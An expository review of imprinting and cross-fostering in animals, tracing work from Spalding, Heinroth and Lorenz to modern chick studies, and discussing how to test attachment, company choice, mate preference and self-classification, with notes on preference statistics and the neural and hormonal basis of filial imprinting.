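# Animals raised by another species: imprinting, cross-fostering and species identity

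## What it means for an animal to be raised by another species

Young animals that grow up with another species often come to treat that species, in some respects, as their own. The most familiar case is the greylag goose. A gosling normally follows its parents on land and water, but if it hatches in an incubator and a person handles it before it has met any goose, it follows the person. The Berlin zoologist Oskar Heinroth (1910) described this behaviour in *Beiträge zur Biologie, namentlich Ethologie und Psychologie der Anatiden*, a long study of ducks, geese and swans. Ducklings in a newly opened incubator press themselves flat and then bolt, whereas goslings look calmly at the human and let themselves be handled. After even a short acquaintance, goslings peep pitifully when the person walks away, and before long they run after the person. One gosling, a few hours out of the incubator,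 was content as long as it could settle under the chair Heinroth was sitting on.

Heinroth tried to get goslings that had been with people to live with geese. He would walk quickly up to a pair leading young of the same age, slip the gosling in among them and hurry off. In the commotion, the adults at first took it for their own and were ready to defend it. But the gosling ran away peeping and joined any person who happened to pass. Heinroth's explanation was that it took people for its parents. He had more success with goslings that had had no contact with people. He put them in his pocket at about a day old and carried them straight to a goose family, where they usually ran after the other goslings. The parents soon noticed the stranger, but accepted it after a day or so if it kept up with the brood. Heinroth's account shows that goslings can attach themselves to people and roughly how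 to prevent it, but he gave no counts, so we don't know how often it happens.

An animal's own species is the one it belongs to by birth, and its foster species is the one that reared it. In hand-rearing, people feed the young animal and keep it warm, so humans are the foster species. Cross-fostering means moving eggs or young to foster parents, which in this report are of another species. The American zoologist C. O. Whitman was using it by 1908 to crossbreed pigeons. When he wanted to cross two species, he had one raise the young of the other, and the grown birds then preferred to mate with their foster parents' species.

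Filial imprinting is the fast early learning by which a young animal comes to recognize, follow and stay near a particular object, normally its parent. Biologists study it mostly in chicks and ducklings, which can walk soon after hatching, but it also occurs in other animals and through senses other than sight. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, a review of the field, describes newborn spiny mice that were exposed to the smell of cinnamon or cumin and came to prefer it, an effect that could last up to ten days. Sexual imprinting is early learning of what a future mate should look or sound like, usually from those who reared the animal. *The coevolution of sexual imprinting by males and females* reports it in more than 100 bird species, as well as in insects, spiders, fishes and mammals. The two processes are related but happen at different times. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds*,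 sexual imprinting typically happens around the time an animal takes on its adult appearance, although experience in infancy may influence it.

The sensitive period is the span of development in which an experience has its strongest and most lasting effect. Older writers called it the "critical period", which suggests that the animal can learn only between a definite start and end. Robledo, Cross and colleagues (2022), in *Back to basics*, report the ethologist Robert Hinde's objection that only the probability of learning changes with age. Socialization, a term used mostly for dogs and wolves, has a more limited meaning. It is early contact that makes an animal accept a species as social company, so a wolf socialized to people does not necessarily follow them as parents or court them.

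### From Spalding to Lorenz

Thomas More described chicks following people in *Utopia* (1516), but *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* (2024) credits the original description of imprinting to Douglas Spalding, a nineteenth-century amateur biologist. In *Instinct, with Original Observations on Young Animals*, an 1873 essay reprinted in 1902, Spalding described experiments on more than fifty chickens to test whether animals have any inborn knowledge. He noticed that chicks will follow any moving object as soon as they can walk. When guided by sight alone, they were no more inclined to follow a hen than a duck or a human. Onlookers thought he had some occult power over his chickens, but they followed him because he had let them do so from the start.

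Spalding got a different result when he tested hearing. He kept nine chicks in a dark flannel bag for a day or two after hatching, then set them down nine or ten feet from a box that hid a hen with her brood. All nine went straight toward the hen's call, which they had never heard before. Biologists now call this a predisposition, a preference for certain stimuli that is present before any experience of them.

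Spalding also found signs of a time limit. He could not get one ten-day-old chick to return to the hen. She followed it and tried to entice it, and he drove it back to her dozens of times with a small branch. He put it under her at night, but in the morning it left her again for the house or for any person it saw. Three other chicks wore hoods over their eyes until they were nearly four days old, and they fled from him in terror when he removed them. He was sure they would have run to him a day earlier. This evidence is thin, and Spalding regretted that his notes on the first case were not fuller.

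Spalding had not asked what happens when the bird grows up. Heinroth did, nearly forty years later. In 1910 a pink-footed goose, paired with a white-fronted gander, had hatched a greylag egg. By December the young greylag was seven months old and much bigger than its foster parents, who were still leading it about. Heinroth could not yet say whether it would join the greylags, the white-fronts or the pink-feet once it was able to breed. Over the following two decades he and his wife Magdalena hand-reared nearly every bird species of Central Europe, each in isolation from other birds. Burkhardt's *Heinroth, Oskar August* explains that they did this to identify innate behaviour, which they took to be any typical behaviour a bird developed without ever having met its own kind.

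Konrad Lorenz, a young Austrian naturalist, sought Heinroth out at the beginning of the 1930s. In 1935 he published the paper that made imprinting a subject of its own. *A new foundation for the study of bird behaviour* (Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen, 2023) describes it as 209 pages of German, nearly incomprehensible in parts, which a famously severe editor accepted without changes. Lorenz admitted that he had borrowed much of it. The gosling example came from Heinroth, and the idea that a bird treats its fellows as separate "companions" came from the physiologist Jakob von Uexküll. According to Burkhardt, Lorenz added the claim that imprinting was distinct from ordinary association learning.

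Two years later, in *The Companion in the Bird's World*, Lorenz gave American ornithologists a short English version with some new observations and translated his German word *Prägung* as "imprinting". Vicedo (2009) notes in *The Father of Ethology and the Foster Mother of Ducks* that the whole paper did not appear in English until 1970. The best-known picture of Lorenz shows geese walking behind him.

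### What Lorenz claimed

Lorenz thought that a bird hatches with much of its social behaviour already formed. The movements of following, begging or courting are fixed, but the bird mostly lacks a target for them. He defined imprinting as the process that supplies this target. It ties these reactions to a species, whereas ordinary acquaintance ties them to an individual.

Lorenz stated that most birds do not recognize their own species by instinct. A young bird raised away from its kind directs at its keeper the behavior it would otherwise direct at other birds. This alone did not surprise Lorenz, since many animals accept a substitute when the normal object of their behavior is missing. But those animals return to the normal object as soon as it is available, and the birds he described did not. Heinroth failed to breed hand-reared great horned owls and ravens because they responded sexually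 to their keepers instead of to each other.

Bird species differ in how readily they accept a substitute parent. Curlews that had hatched artificially and had never seen any living creature but their keeper still only tried to escape from him. Mallard ducklings ran away from the Muscovy duck that had hatched them, and for a long time Lorenz believed they would not accept a human either. Then he imitated the mother's call to seven ducklings while they were drying, and they followed him as closely as they would have followed her, as long as he kept calling. When he fell silent for any length of time, they gave the peeping call of lost ducklings. Greylags were the least particular and greeted practically anything that moved or made a sound. Lorenz compared imprinting to a medieval artist drawing a zodiac figure around the stars, who has more freedom when there are fewer stars to fit in.

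He also held that the learning happens in a definite and often very short period. For the young partridge, he put it at a few hours, starting as the chick dries off and ending before it can stand. For the greylag gosling, the decisive moment is the first time it looks up and greets something. After that, he wrote, only "very forceful means" will get it to follow anything else.

Lorenz called imprinting "totally irreversible". His best evidence was a gosling he kept away from other geese for over a week in 1936, until he was sure that it would follow people. He then gave it to a turkey hen. For two weeks the gosling used her for warmth and stayed casually near her, but whenever Lorenz walked past, it left her and followed him. He did this only three times, for about a minute each, to avoid training it. When the gosling needed less warming, it left the turkey for good and waited by the front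 door for a person to come out. The design is clever because the gosling got nearly all its practice during this period with the turkey. Still, observing one gosling for about three weeks is not enough to support a claim about the rest of a bird's life.

A South American bittern at the Amsterdam zoo clarifies what Lorenz meant by irreversible. Its keeper, Portielje, had raised it, and as an adult it courted people. It refused a female at first, but accepted her after they had spent a considerable time alone together, and raised several broods with her. Yet whenever Portielje appeared, the male drove her off the nest and invited him to step in and incubate. Lorenz took this as evidence of irreversibility because the preference had survived successful breeding, though the breeding could also be taken as evidence against it. Later experimenters asked whether the preference itself can shift.

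A chick follows its parent or begs from it, and the parent's species determines what the chick will try to mate with as an adult, more than a year later in some birds. The mate does not have to be the individual that raised it, which is why imprinting is said to attach a bird to a species and not to an individual. Lorenz called this "super-individual conditioning".

The learning can therefore be complete long before the behaviour appears. Lorenz's example was a Muscovy drake from a clutch hatched by a pair of greylag geese. The family broke up early, and from their seventh week the young Muscovies ignored geese and kept company with one another and with other Muscovies, as normal Muscovies do. Ten months later the drake, the only male in the brood, became sexually active and pursued greylags, without distinguishing males from females. If his upbringing was the cause, it must have had its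 effect in those first seven weeks, when he was far too young to court. This is again a single bird, but the case counts against the idea that an animal learns whom to court by courting.

Lorenz used these points to distinguish imprinting from associative learning, which an animal can at least partly undo. He thought imprinting was more like the development of an embryo. Cells moved from one part of a frog embryo to another develop to suit their new surroundings if they are moved early enough, but otherwise become what they would have been in the old place. Lorenz conceded that whether to call imprinting a kind of learning was a dispute about concepts. Present-day researchers such as McCabe call it learning, and say it is rapid but not instantaneous.

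Several of Lorenz's claims have not held up as he stated them. Psychologists, zoologists and psychoanalysts were already questioning them in a series of London seminars between 1959 and 1963. According to Robledo and colleagues, the critical period, irreversibility and the precedence of species over individual all turned out to be less clear than Lorenz had said. Some of the overstatement came from his popularizers. Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen quote the nomination for his 1973 Nobel Prize, according to which a newborn duckling follows the first moving object it sees, whether that is its mother, a cardboard box or a balloon, but Lorenz's own mallards followed him only when he quacked.

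### Four meanings of "species identity"

Lorenz wrote that the chief task of imprinting was to establish "a sort of consciousness of species" in the young bird, though he half apologized for the word "consciousness". People who say that a hand-reared goose thinks it is human omit that reservation. "Species identity" is a loose label for at least four things. The first is attachment, a bond to a particular individual, which an animal shows by seeking that individual under stress and exploring more freely in its presence. The second is choice of company, meaning which species an animal stays with when it could stay with another. The third is mate preference, meaning which species it courts. The fourth is self-classification, in which the animal places itself in a category such as human or chimpanzee.

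An animal can direct different social behaviours at different species. The Muscovy drake lived with Muscovies and courted geese. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* describes the same split in a mallard drake that greylags raise together with mallard siblings. It courts greylags but flocks with mallards, because it learns from its siblings whom to flock with. We can't tell from either drake's behaviour whether he considered himself a duck or a goose, or whether ducks have any such view of themselves. Similarly, saying that the gosling under Heinroth's chair took people for its parents describes how it treated them, and it could do that without having any view of what it was itself.

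## How to test what a cross-reared animal has learned

Lorenz kept a tame jackdaw, a small crow, that directed different social behaviours at three species. It kept company with hooded crows, courted people, and cared for a young jackdaw as a parent would. Someone who saw only its courtship might have concluded that it took itself for a human, but its care for the young jackdaw would have seemed normal on its own. Attachment, choice of company, mate preference and self-classification therefore need separate tests.

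### The "companion" concept

Lorenz explained the behaviour of such birds with von Uexküll's idea of the "companion". The German word, *Kumpan*, means someone whose company one keeps for a single purpose, such as hunting or drinking. Similarly, a bird may treat the same animal as something different in each role it plays.

Lorenz's best example is a mallard whose ducklings have just hatched. She defends any duckling that gives a distress call, and the call is nearly the same in many species of duck. But she only lets a duckling stay near her if its down has the right colour pattern, which differs between species. When an experimenter picks up a Muscovy duckling and it peeps, she rescues it as she would her own. When the same duckling then tries to join her brood, she attacks it and may kill it. Lorenz inferred that the mother does not yet perceive a duckling as a single thing, and that the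 call triggers her defence while the down pattern triggers her care. Six or seven weeks later she recognises her own young individually and decides which ducklings to defend on that basis.

Lorenz distinguished five companions: parent, child, mate, social companion and sibling. The ornithologist A. L. Rand attacked this scheme in *Lorenz's Objective Method of Interpreting Bird Behavior* (1941), a letter to the journal that had published it. He pointed out that one could keep dividing forever, separating a parent that warns from a parent that feeds, or even water to drink, water to bathe in and water to avoid. He also complained that Lorenz had not considered learning. Lorenz's jackdaws had once attacked him for carrying a wet black bathing suit, apparently because they defend anything black and dangling as if it were a captured jackdaw, but nobody had checked what experience contributed to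 this.

Rand's objection is a good one if the five companions are meant to explain behaviour. The mallard might also perceive the duckling as a single thing and still respond differently to its voice and its down. For choosing tests, though, it is enough that an animal can direct different behaviours at different species, as Lorenz's hand-reared greylags did. They followed him down the Danube when he swam, and ignored other geese as long as they were on the ground or the water. Once in the air, they ignored him and flew after other greylags, whose wings show a pale grey and black pattern only in flight. The same goose could therefore seem bonded to people in one test and normal in another.

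### Attachment to an individual

A hand-reared gosling that prefers its keeper to a goose may be attached to that keeper, or it may like people in general. To find out which, the tester has to compare how it responds to the keeper and to an unfamiliar person. Testers usually make the animal slightly uneasy, for instance by putting it in an unfamiliar room, and see whom it seeks and whether it explores more when the keeper is there. Researchers who study dogs do this with a set sequence of strangers and short separations. A clear difference in how the animal responds to the two people would count as attachment.

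One can test nestlings by exchanging their parents. Rowley (1980), in *Parent-Offspring Recognition in a Cockatoo, the Galah, Cacatua Roseicapilla*, swapped broods between the nests of galahs, which are pink and grey Australian cockatoos. The nestlings begin to recognize their parents' calls in their fifth week, and they do not beg from the foster parents until they are very hungry. Since the foster parents were also galahs, the nestlings must have been distinguishing individuals. A tester who tried only very hungry nestlings could easily have missed this.

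This kind of test does not show how the animal regards other members of the keeper's species, since a gosling could be attached to one person and run from all others. It also does not predict whom the gosling will court.

### Choice of company

To test which species an animal prefers as company, the tester offers it strangers of its own species and of the foster species and records how long it stays near each. The strangers should be of the animal's own sex, or the test should take place outside the breeding season, because otherwise an interest in mating can look like sociability. If cross-reared animals spend more time with the foster species than animals reared by their own kind do, rearing has probably changed their choice. Time alone does not show whether the animal likes the foster species or is merely afraid of its own.

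A test is better still if the animal can actually join either group, which happens in Australia without an experimenter. In 1986 Rowley and Graeme Chapman described wild galahs reared by pink cockatoos, also called Major Mitchell's cockatoos. Both species nest in tree hollows of about the same size at the same time of year. They lay every other day and do not incubate until there are at least three eggs, so a hollow with eggs is often unattended, and sometimes a pair of each species lays in the same one. When the two pairs meet, the smaller galahs lose the hollow, and the pink cockatoos incubate the mixed clutch.

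Galahs reared in this way lived with pink cockatoos and ignored other galahs, though they were free to join them. This is much stronger evidence of which company they prefer than a test lasting a few minutes in a cage. They also ate the pink cockatoos' more varied diet and adopted some of their calls, while their other calls remained those of galahs. *Cockatoo flying behaviour* (Davis, 1999), a short note on these findings, reports that fostered galahs flew like pink cockatoos when in a flock of them and like galahs otherwise.

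When researchers swapped eggs between the nests of great tits and blue tits, the young grew up to forage at heights in the trees typical of their foster parents. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, a review of research methods, cites this as evidence of social learning. But a bird can learn where to look for food from another species without wanting to live or mate with it, so its foraging habits should not be used to measure which species it prefers to live or mate with. The review also advises against such swaps in endangered species or species with a small range.

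Lorenz's goose-reared Muscovy ducks kept company with their own species, but they had grown up together, so each could have learned from its Muscovy siblings. The galahs may have had pink cockatoo nestmates as well as pink cockatoo parents. Researchers therefore can't tell from either case what the young learned from their foster parents and what they learned from the other young in the nest.

### Mate preference

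To test mate preference, the tester presents a sexually mature animal with a possible mate of each species and counts its courtship displays. More courtship of the foster species is evidence that rearing shaped the preference, provided that animals reared by their own species do not show the same bias. Pairing is a poorer measure because it also depends on the partner's choice. In Western Australia, one of the fostered female galahs tried as an adult to nestle up to a male pink cockatoo, who rejected her every time. Her preference was obvious, but it would not have shown up in a list of breeding pairs.

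Burley (2006), in *An Eye for Detail*, used a single species to test whether animals prefer the same traits in companions as in mates. She fitted adult zebra finches with artificial white crests, which had a vertical black stripe in one colony and a horizontal one in another. Young of both sexes grew up to prefer mates with the kind of crest they had been reared among, but neither sex sought the company of crested birds of its own sex. Without this second comparison, a reader could have mistaken the mate preference for a general liking for crested birds.

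Burley then measured the strength of the preference by setting it against a preference for red leg bands. Female zebra finches from an ordinary colony without crests preferred males with red leg bands to males with crests, but females with crested parents chose the crested males. In a third experiment, mothers and fathers wore different crests, and both sons and daughters imprinted on the mother's. All these birds were zebra finches reared by zebra finches, so the experiments are about learning what a mate looks like, and a foreign species differs in far more than a crest. They do show that a bird can learn a preference in mates without learning the same preference in social companions.

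A courtship test can't establish how long a bird's preference will last or what the bird thinks it is. We can't conclude that a male thinks he belongs to another species because he courts its females, any more than we can conclude that a male zebra finch thinks he is female because he courts females.

### Self-classification

Testing self-classification requires a task in which the animal sorts a set of items that includes itself. The closest approach is to have a chimpanzee sort photographs of humans and chimpanzees, then give it a photograph of itself. If it put its own photograph with the humans and those of unfamiliar chimpanzees with the chimpanzees, that would be some evidence that it classes itself with humans. But it might still be sorting by familiarity, putting everyone it knows in one pile.

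Geese and ducks do not sort photographs of themselves, so for most animals in the cross-fostering literature there is no evidence about which species, if any, they consider themselves to be.

### Counting courtships and counting birds

A simple way to express the result of a courtship test is a preference index:

(F − C) / (F + C)

F is the number of times the animal courted the foster species, and C is the number of times it courted its own. The index is 1 if it courted only the foster species, −1 if it courted only its own, and 0 if it courted both equally. In an invented example, a male courts the foster species 170 times and his own 10 times, so his index is (170 − 10)/(170 + 10), or 0.89. A male with counts of 17 and 1 also gets 0.89, so the raw counts should always appear next to the index. A male that courts neither species has no index, and scoring him as 0 would wrongly imply that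 he courted both equally.

Now suppose the 170 and 10 come from twelve tests of this one male, and that he favoured the foster species in all twelve. If he had no preference and each test were like a coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 4,096. We can be confident that he prefers the foster species, but we have learned almost nothing about whether rearing by that species has this effect on birds in general. He may be unusual, and testing him again can't show whether he is.

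For the same total number of tests, testing more birds gives a more precise average than retesting the same ones. If B is the variance in preference between birds and W is the variance between repeated tests of the same bird, then testing n birds k times each gives an average index with a variance of B/n + W/(nk). Suppose B is 0.16 and W is 0.12. Testing one bird twelve times gives a variance of 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, which is a standard error of about 0.41 on a scale from −1 to 1. Testing twelve birds once each gives a variance of about 0.023, which is a standard error of 0.15. Testing the single bird a thousand times would still leave a standard error of 0.40. A researcher with only one bird also cannot estimate B.

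Pooling the courtships of several birds causes a related problem. Suppose two more males each court the foster species 5 times and their own 15 times, an index of −0.5. Together the three males court the foster species 180 times and their own 40 times, so the pooled index is 0.64, but the average of their separate indices is −0.04. The pooled figure suggests a strong preference for the foster species because the first male courted far more often than the other two, which preferred their own. Each bird should therefore contribute one number. If several birds came from the same foster nest, even one number per bird may overstate the amount of independent evidence, since anything peculiar about the nest affects them all.

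### Controls

The animals presented in a choice test should be strangers to the test subject. If one of them reared the subject or lived in the next cage, an attachment to that individual can be mistaken for a preference for its species. It also helps to use several strangers from each species, since otherwise the result may be due to one attractive female.

The two females offered to a male in a choice test should be equally active. He may court whichever female responds to him, and a female of his own species is more likely to understand his display, which would hide a preference for the foster species. A lively foster-species female beside a frightened female of his own species would exaggerate that preference. Testers can match the females for activity beforehand, or use models or recordings, though a model may lack something that matters to the bird.

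Researchers can attribute a preference to the foster parents only if they know that the animal had no chance to learn it elsewhere, such as from siblings, animals in neighbouring cages or the people who fed it. Testing also gives the animal experience. A male that meets females of both species in his first test is no longer inexperienced in his second, which is another reason why twelve tests of one bird are hard to interpret. Finally, researchers should put some animals reared by their own species through exactly the same procedure for comparison. Burley's tests of ordinary females showed that they normally prefer red leg bands to crests.

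### What researchers usually measure

*A systematic review of methodologies for studying behavioral imprinting*, by Chamberlain, Kacelnik and colleagues, covers 176 articles containing 192 experiments. Birds were the subjects in 69 per cent of them. The largest group, 71 experiments, dealt with filial imprinting in birds that can walk soon after hatching. Much of the work on birds used the domestic chicken and the zebra finch.

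Of the 93 experiments on filial imprinting, 78 measured whether the young animal followed something or how close it stayed to it. Only 17 had the young imprint on live animals. The rest are useful for studying how a chick learns, but a chick that has learned to approach an artificial object has no foster species. By contrast, 72 of the 82 experiments on sexual imprinting used live animals. Fewer than half of the 82 counted sexual behaviour. Another 28 measured closeness, which on its own can't distinguish a bird that wants a mate from one that wants company, and the remaining 17 were questionnaires given to people about their partners and parents.

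The review sorts imprinting into six kinds, which concern parents, mates, hosts, food, home territory and predators. None covers choice of companions in later life or self-classification. This may be partly because the search used fourteen set phrases, such as "sexual imprinting", and would have missed a cross-fostering study that contained none of them. But the timing of the tests also suggests that researchers rarely studied companionship in later life. They tested filial imprinting in dependent young in 81 of 93 experiments and sexual imprinting only in adults, so they would usually miss a bird that changes companions in between, as the Muscovy drake did.

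Chamberlain and colleagues also found little work on filial imprinting in birds that hatch helpless, which can't follow anything for their first days or weeks. They found no study that exposed such nestlings to a stimulus early and tested them once they could move about. They point out that few people have looked at whether the social setting affects imprinting, although young songbirds learn differently from a recording when a living adult is in view.

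## How a newly hatched chick becomes attached to what it sees

Researchers who study filial imprinting usually give the chick a coloured box or ball in place of a mother, so that they can control what it sees and for how long. A box resembles a hen much less than a duck or a person does, so these experiments also give some idea of how few of a hen's features an object needs for a chick to become attached to it.

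### What the chick must see, and for how long

*Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) describes the standard procedure. The chick hatches in darkness to limit what it can learn beforehand. At about 24 hours old, it spends an hour or two in front of a conspicuous object. It then returns to a dark incubator until the test, when it can approach either the familiar object or a new one. A chick near its familiar object snuggles up to it and twitters softly, and it calls shrilly if the experimenter removes the object. At first a chick will approach almost anything conspicuous, but after some time with one object it avoids others.

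The usual measure is a preference score, the percentage of a chick's total approach that goes to the familiar object. A score of 100 means the chick approached only that object, and 50 means no preference. McCabe notes that a chick that approaches neither object also scores 50. Chicks may prefer one object before any training. In one experiment, untrained chicks slightly preferred a flashing red light to a yellow one, and training on red produced a stronger preference than training on yellow. The best design therefore uses two objects that work equally well and trains half the chicks on each.

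In general, the easier an object is for a human to notice, the better it works for imprinting. Ducklings followed objects larger than a matchbox and pecked at smaller ones. Chicks most readily approached round objects 10 to 20 centimetres across, and red and blue worked better than yellow and green. Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, also found that newly hatched chicks spontaneously approach large, red things. Movement and sound help, though a chick can imprint on a still object. A stuffed hen works no better than a box, and in some experiments chicks needed longer with the hen to reach the same score.

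A chick that spends 15 minutes with a rotating, brightly lit box can form a preference for it that lasts at least two days. An hour of training produces about the same preference score, but the preference is harder to weaken. Researchers trained chicks for 15 or 60 minutes and showed half of them a second, unfamiliar object the next day. This weakened the preference for the original object less in the chicks trained for 60 minutes.

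A chick's preference for a familiar object develops unevenly. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes an experiment in which chicks trained on a red or yellow object could press a pedal to see either colour. After 15 minutes of training they chose the new colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. This brief interest in slight novelty may help a chick learn what its mother looks like from different sides.

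Sleep also affects imprinting. In an experiment that McCabe describes, each chick had six hours of rest in the dark after training and six hours in which its running wheel turned for a minute every half-hour. Only the order differed. Chicks that rested first had an average score of 85, while those that were disturbed first averaged 56 and showed no evidence of imprinting.

### Where the chick stores what it has seen

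The memory depends on a small area of the forebrain called the intermediate medial mesopallium, or IMM. If researchers remove it on both sides before training, the chick does not imprint. These chicks can still learn to tell two objects apart when rewarded, so poor vision alone does not explain why they fail to imprint.

Researchers have also put information into the IMM directly, by stimulating it electrically in chicks for a total of five hours at either 1.5 or 4.5 pulses per second. When the chicks later saw lights flashing at these two rates, they approached the one that matched their stimulation. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain did not have this effect.

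The two sides of the IMM have different roles. If surgeons destroy the right side soon after training and the left side a day later, the chick no longer recognizes its object. If they destroy the left side first and the right side a day later, the chick still recognizes it. In the day before it is destroyed, the right side apparently helps to establish a second memory elsewhere in the brain, though nobody has yet found where.

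In 1984 Gabriel Horn and Brian McCabe compared several of these lesion experiments. Losing the IMM eliminated a learned preference for a coloured box or cylinder but only weakened a preference for a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the presumed ancestor of the domestic chicken, so something other than the memory was drawing chicks to the fowl.

### The attraction to heads and lifelike movement

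Mark Johnson and Horn proposed that two systems produce the attachment. One is a predisposition to approach things with certain features of a living animal, above all a head and neck. The other is the learning system in the IMM, which stores a memory of whatever the chick has spent time near. In nature, the predisposition would bring the chick to its mother, and the chick would then learn to recognize her.

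Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn separated the two in 1985. They showed day-old chicks a rotating red box, a rotating stuffed fowl or only white light, and gave them a choice between the box and the fowl either 2 or 24 hours later. As one would expect, training moved the chicks' preference towards the object they had seen. But in all three groups the preference for the fowl was stronger at 24 hours than at 2, even in the chicks trained on the box. The gap between trained and untrained chicks stayed the same. The result fits a simple sum:

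preference for the fowl = preference of an untrained chick of that age + effect of training

The first term, the predisposition toward fowl, grew over the day, while the second did not. The predisposition needs a trigger to develop, but the chick doesn't have to see a fowl. Chicks that spent two hours in a running wheel in complete darkness developed it by the next day, while chicks left undisturbed in the incubator did not. Chicks that had already developed the predisposition could still imprint on the red box.

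To find out what attracted the chicks, Johnson and Horn cut up stuffed fowls and rearranged the parts. Chicks preferred the intact fowl only when the alternative had no recognizable fowl features, such as a box covered in small pieces of pelt. They did not prefer it to a head and neck alone, a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, which eats chicks. According to *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*, the evidence that chicks are drawn to the head was mostly indirect, because it relied on chicks showing no preference between objects. There is now more direct evidence. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that two-day-old chicks that had never seen a face preferred human faces to scrambled versions with matching colours. *Face processing in animal models* reports that in chicks with no experience of faces, some neurons respond more to an upright face-like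 pattern than to an inverted one.

Chicks also favour things that move like animals, for example by starting on their own or changing speed. Some of these preferences are short-lived, as Versace, Ragusa and Vallortigara (2019), in *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks*, found for changes of speed. Chicks may even be sensitive to whether two animals face each other. Morandi-Raikova, Zanon and Vallortigara (2026), in *The naive brain detects face-to-face biological motion*, showed moving points of light to chicks with no visual experience. The points traced two hens, either facing each other or back to back. The researchers found a selective response in a part of the forebrain comparable to the mammalian prefrontal cortex, but not in the older regions associated with detecting lifelike movement. It is less clear how much these attractions contribute to attachment,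 because a chick might also approach a moving thing to eat it.

### What opens and closes the sensitive period

Estimates of the sensitive period for filial imprinting vary widely. In experiments that Eckhard Hess published in 1959, ducklings responded most at about 15 hours after hatching and hardly at all by 30 hours. Other researchers got chicks to start following an object that also made a sound as late as ten days after hatching. *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching* puts the period for chicks at roughly days one to three.

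The opening of the sensitive period for imprinting depends on a thyroid hormone, T3. Its level in the chick's brain rises as hatching approaches and peaks just before the chick emerges. Imprinting training then causes more T3 to enter the brain from the blood, and chicks do not imprint if researchers block this inflow. Chicks four to six days old usually can no longer imprint, but *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that they can about half an hour after an injection of T3, even one given only into the IMM, a forebrain region involved in imprinting. Caffeine does not have this effect, so T3 probably does more than make the chick alert. Together, these results are strong evidence that T3 helps cause the sensitive period to open.

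T3 seems to affect more than the memory of a parent. *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3* reports that the hormone also revives the early attraction to animate things. In *Perihatch surge of thyroid hormone drives cognitive flexibility in newborn chicks* (2024), imprinted chicks adapted better than unimprinted ones when the rules of a task changed, and T3 gave unimprinted chicks a similar advantage.

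Learning helps to end the sensitive period. A chick that is attached to one object fears and avoids new ones, so it rarely spends enough time near them to learn about them. This fear can be mistaken for a loss of the ability to imprint. If experimenters keep the chick with a new object for long enough, the fear fades and the chick can become attached to it. Ducklings reared in diffuse light, with no patterns to look at, stayed responsive for longer than usual. This fits Heinroth's greater success with goslings that had had no contact with people.

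Chicks that spend their first four days in the dark also stop imprinting unless they receive the hormone T3, so learning can't fully explain why the imprinting period ends. McCabe notes that T3 can't extend the period beyond about ten days, so something else must eventually end it.

### How stable the preference is

Eric Salzen and Cornelius Meyer hung a coloured ball in each chick's cage for three days and then replaced it with a ball of another colour for three more. The chicks came to prefer the second ball. When other researchers repeated this and then isolated the chicks for three days, the preference for the first ball returned. The chicks had evidently changed their preference without forgetting the first object.

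In *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, Lemaire, Rucco and colleagues (2021) followed about 130 chicks for six days. Each chick lived alone between two computer screens. On the first day, one screen showed either a moving blue cube or a moving green hourglass for 14 hours. Some chicks saw the same object for two more days, 42 hours in all, while others saw a pink cylinder on those days. In the tests, the two screens showed different objects and a camera recorded which one the chick stayed near. The last two columns give the number of chicks that preferred their first object, had no clear preference, or preferred the other object.

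| Exposure | Choice and test days | Blue first | Green first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | First or unfamiliar object, days 2–6 | 10 / 5 / 1 | 7 / 6 / 3 |
| 42 hours | First or unfamiliar object, days 4–6 | 14 / 2 / 0 | 10 / 4 / 2 |
| 14 hours, then two days of pink | First or unfamiliar object, days 4–6 | 17 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 6 / 8 |
| 14 hours, then two days of pink | First object or pink, days 4–6 | 1 / 9 / 5 | 2 / 9 / 5 |

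Chicks exposed to a green object for 14 hours spent 65 per cent of their time near it on day 2, but only 52 per cent on day 4. Chicks exposed to a blue object for the same time stayed at about 62 per cent throughout. After 42 hours of exposure, both groups were stable, at an average of 69 per cent. Longer exposure therefore made the preference steadier, but even then not every chick preferred its first object.

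With sixteen chicks in a group, the difference between 10 and 7 could easily be chance, but the difference between 17 out of 17 and 2 out of 16 is too large for that. Lemaire and colleagues attribute the larger difference to a predisposition towards blue, which seems likely, though the objects also differed in shape. Less time near the green object can't explain it, since both groups had spent nearly all of the exposure period close to their screens. The unfamiliar object for the green group was the blue one, so repeated testing may itself have given these chicks a chance to imprint on it.

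Chicks treated identically also differed in which object they preferred. Even after 42 hours with the green object, two preferred the one they had not been reared with. Lemaire and colleagues do not know whether such differences come from genes or from chance events in development.

*Spontaneous biases enhance generalization in the neonate brain* explains the differences between colours with a simple model, in which a chick starts with certain preferences and exposure updates them. The model explained 98 per cent of the variation in average preferences after one day with red, but only 39 per cent after one day with yellow, when preferences had changed little. After five days, it explained 81 per cent for red and 74 per cent for yellow.

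### Which foster parents work best

A newly hatched chick can become attached to an object instead of a bird. Laboratories routinely give a lone chick a red cylinder for company, as in *Novel object recognition in the dorsomedial and ventral hippocampus*. In *Distinct early-life mechanisms of quantity discrimination in domestic chicks*, chicks became attached to seven small red balls after a day with them hanging in the cage. Chicks in *Automated Analysis of Behavioural Variability and Filial Imprinting of Chicks (G. gallus)* (2015) became strongly attached to a robot that did not look like a chicken.

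People can act as parents to young birds for much longer than a laboratory test lasts. For *Reduced metabolism supports hypoxic flight in the high-flying bar-headed goose (Anser indicus)*, two researchers each spent several weeks as foster parent to a group of goslings. When the first group was old enough to fly, they trained outdoors beside their foster parent, who rode a bicycle and later a motor scooter.

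A living foster parent probably holds a chick's attachment better than a box does. In one experiment, chicks spent their first two days with either a live hen or a toy windmill, and then three days with a moving cup. Only the windmill chicks became attached to the cup. Yet chicks that spent three days with one hen and three with another came to prefer the second hen. Bolhuis suggests that a hen engages both the memory and the predisposition, so another hen can replace her but a cup can't. If he is right, a duck or a person should also have an advantage over a box, because both have heads and move like animals. The predisposition would also do little to draw a chick away from a foster duck and back to hens, since it does not distinguish ducks from hens.

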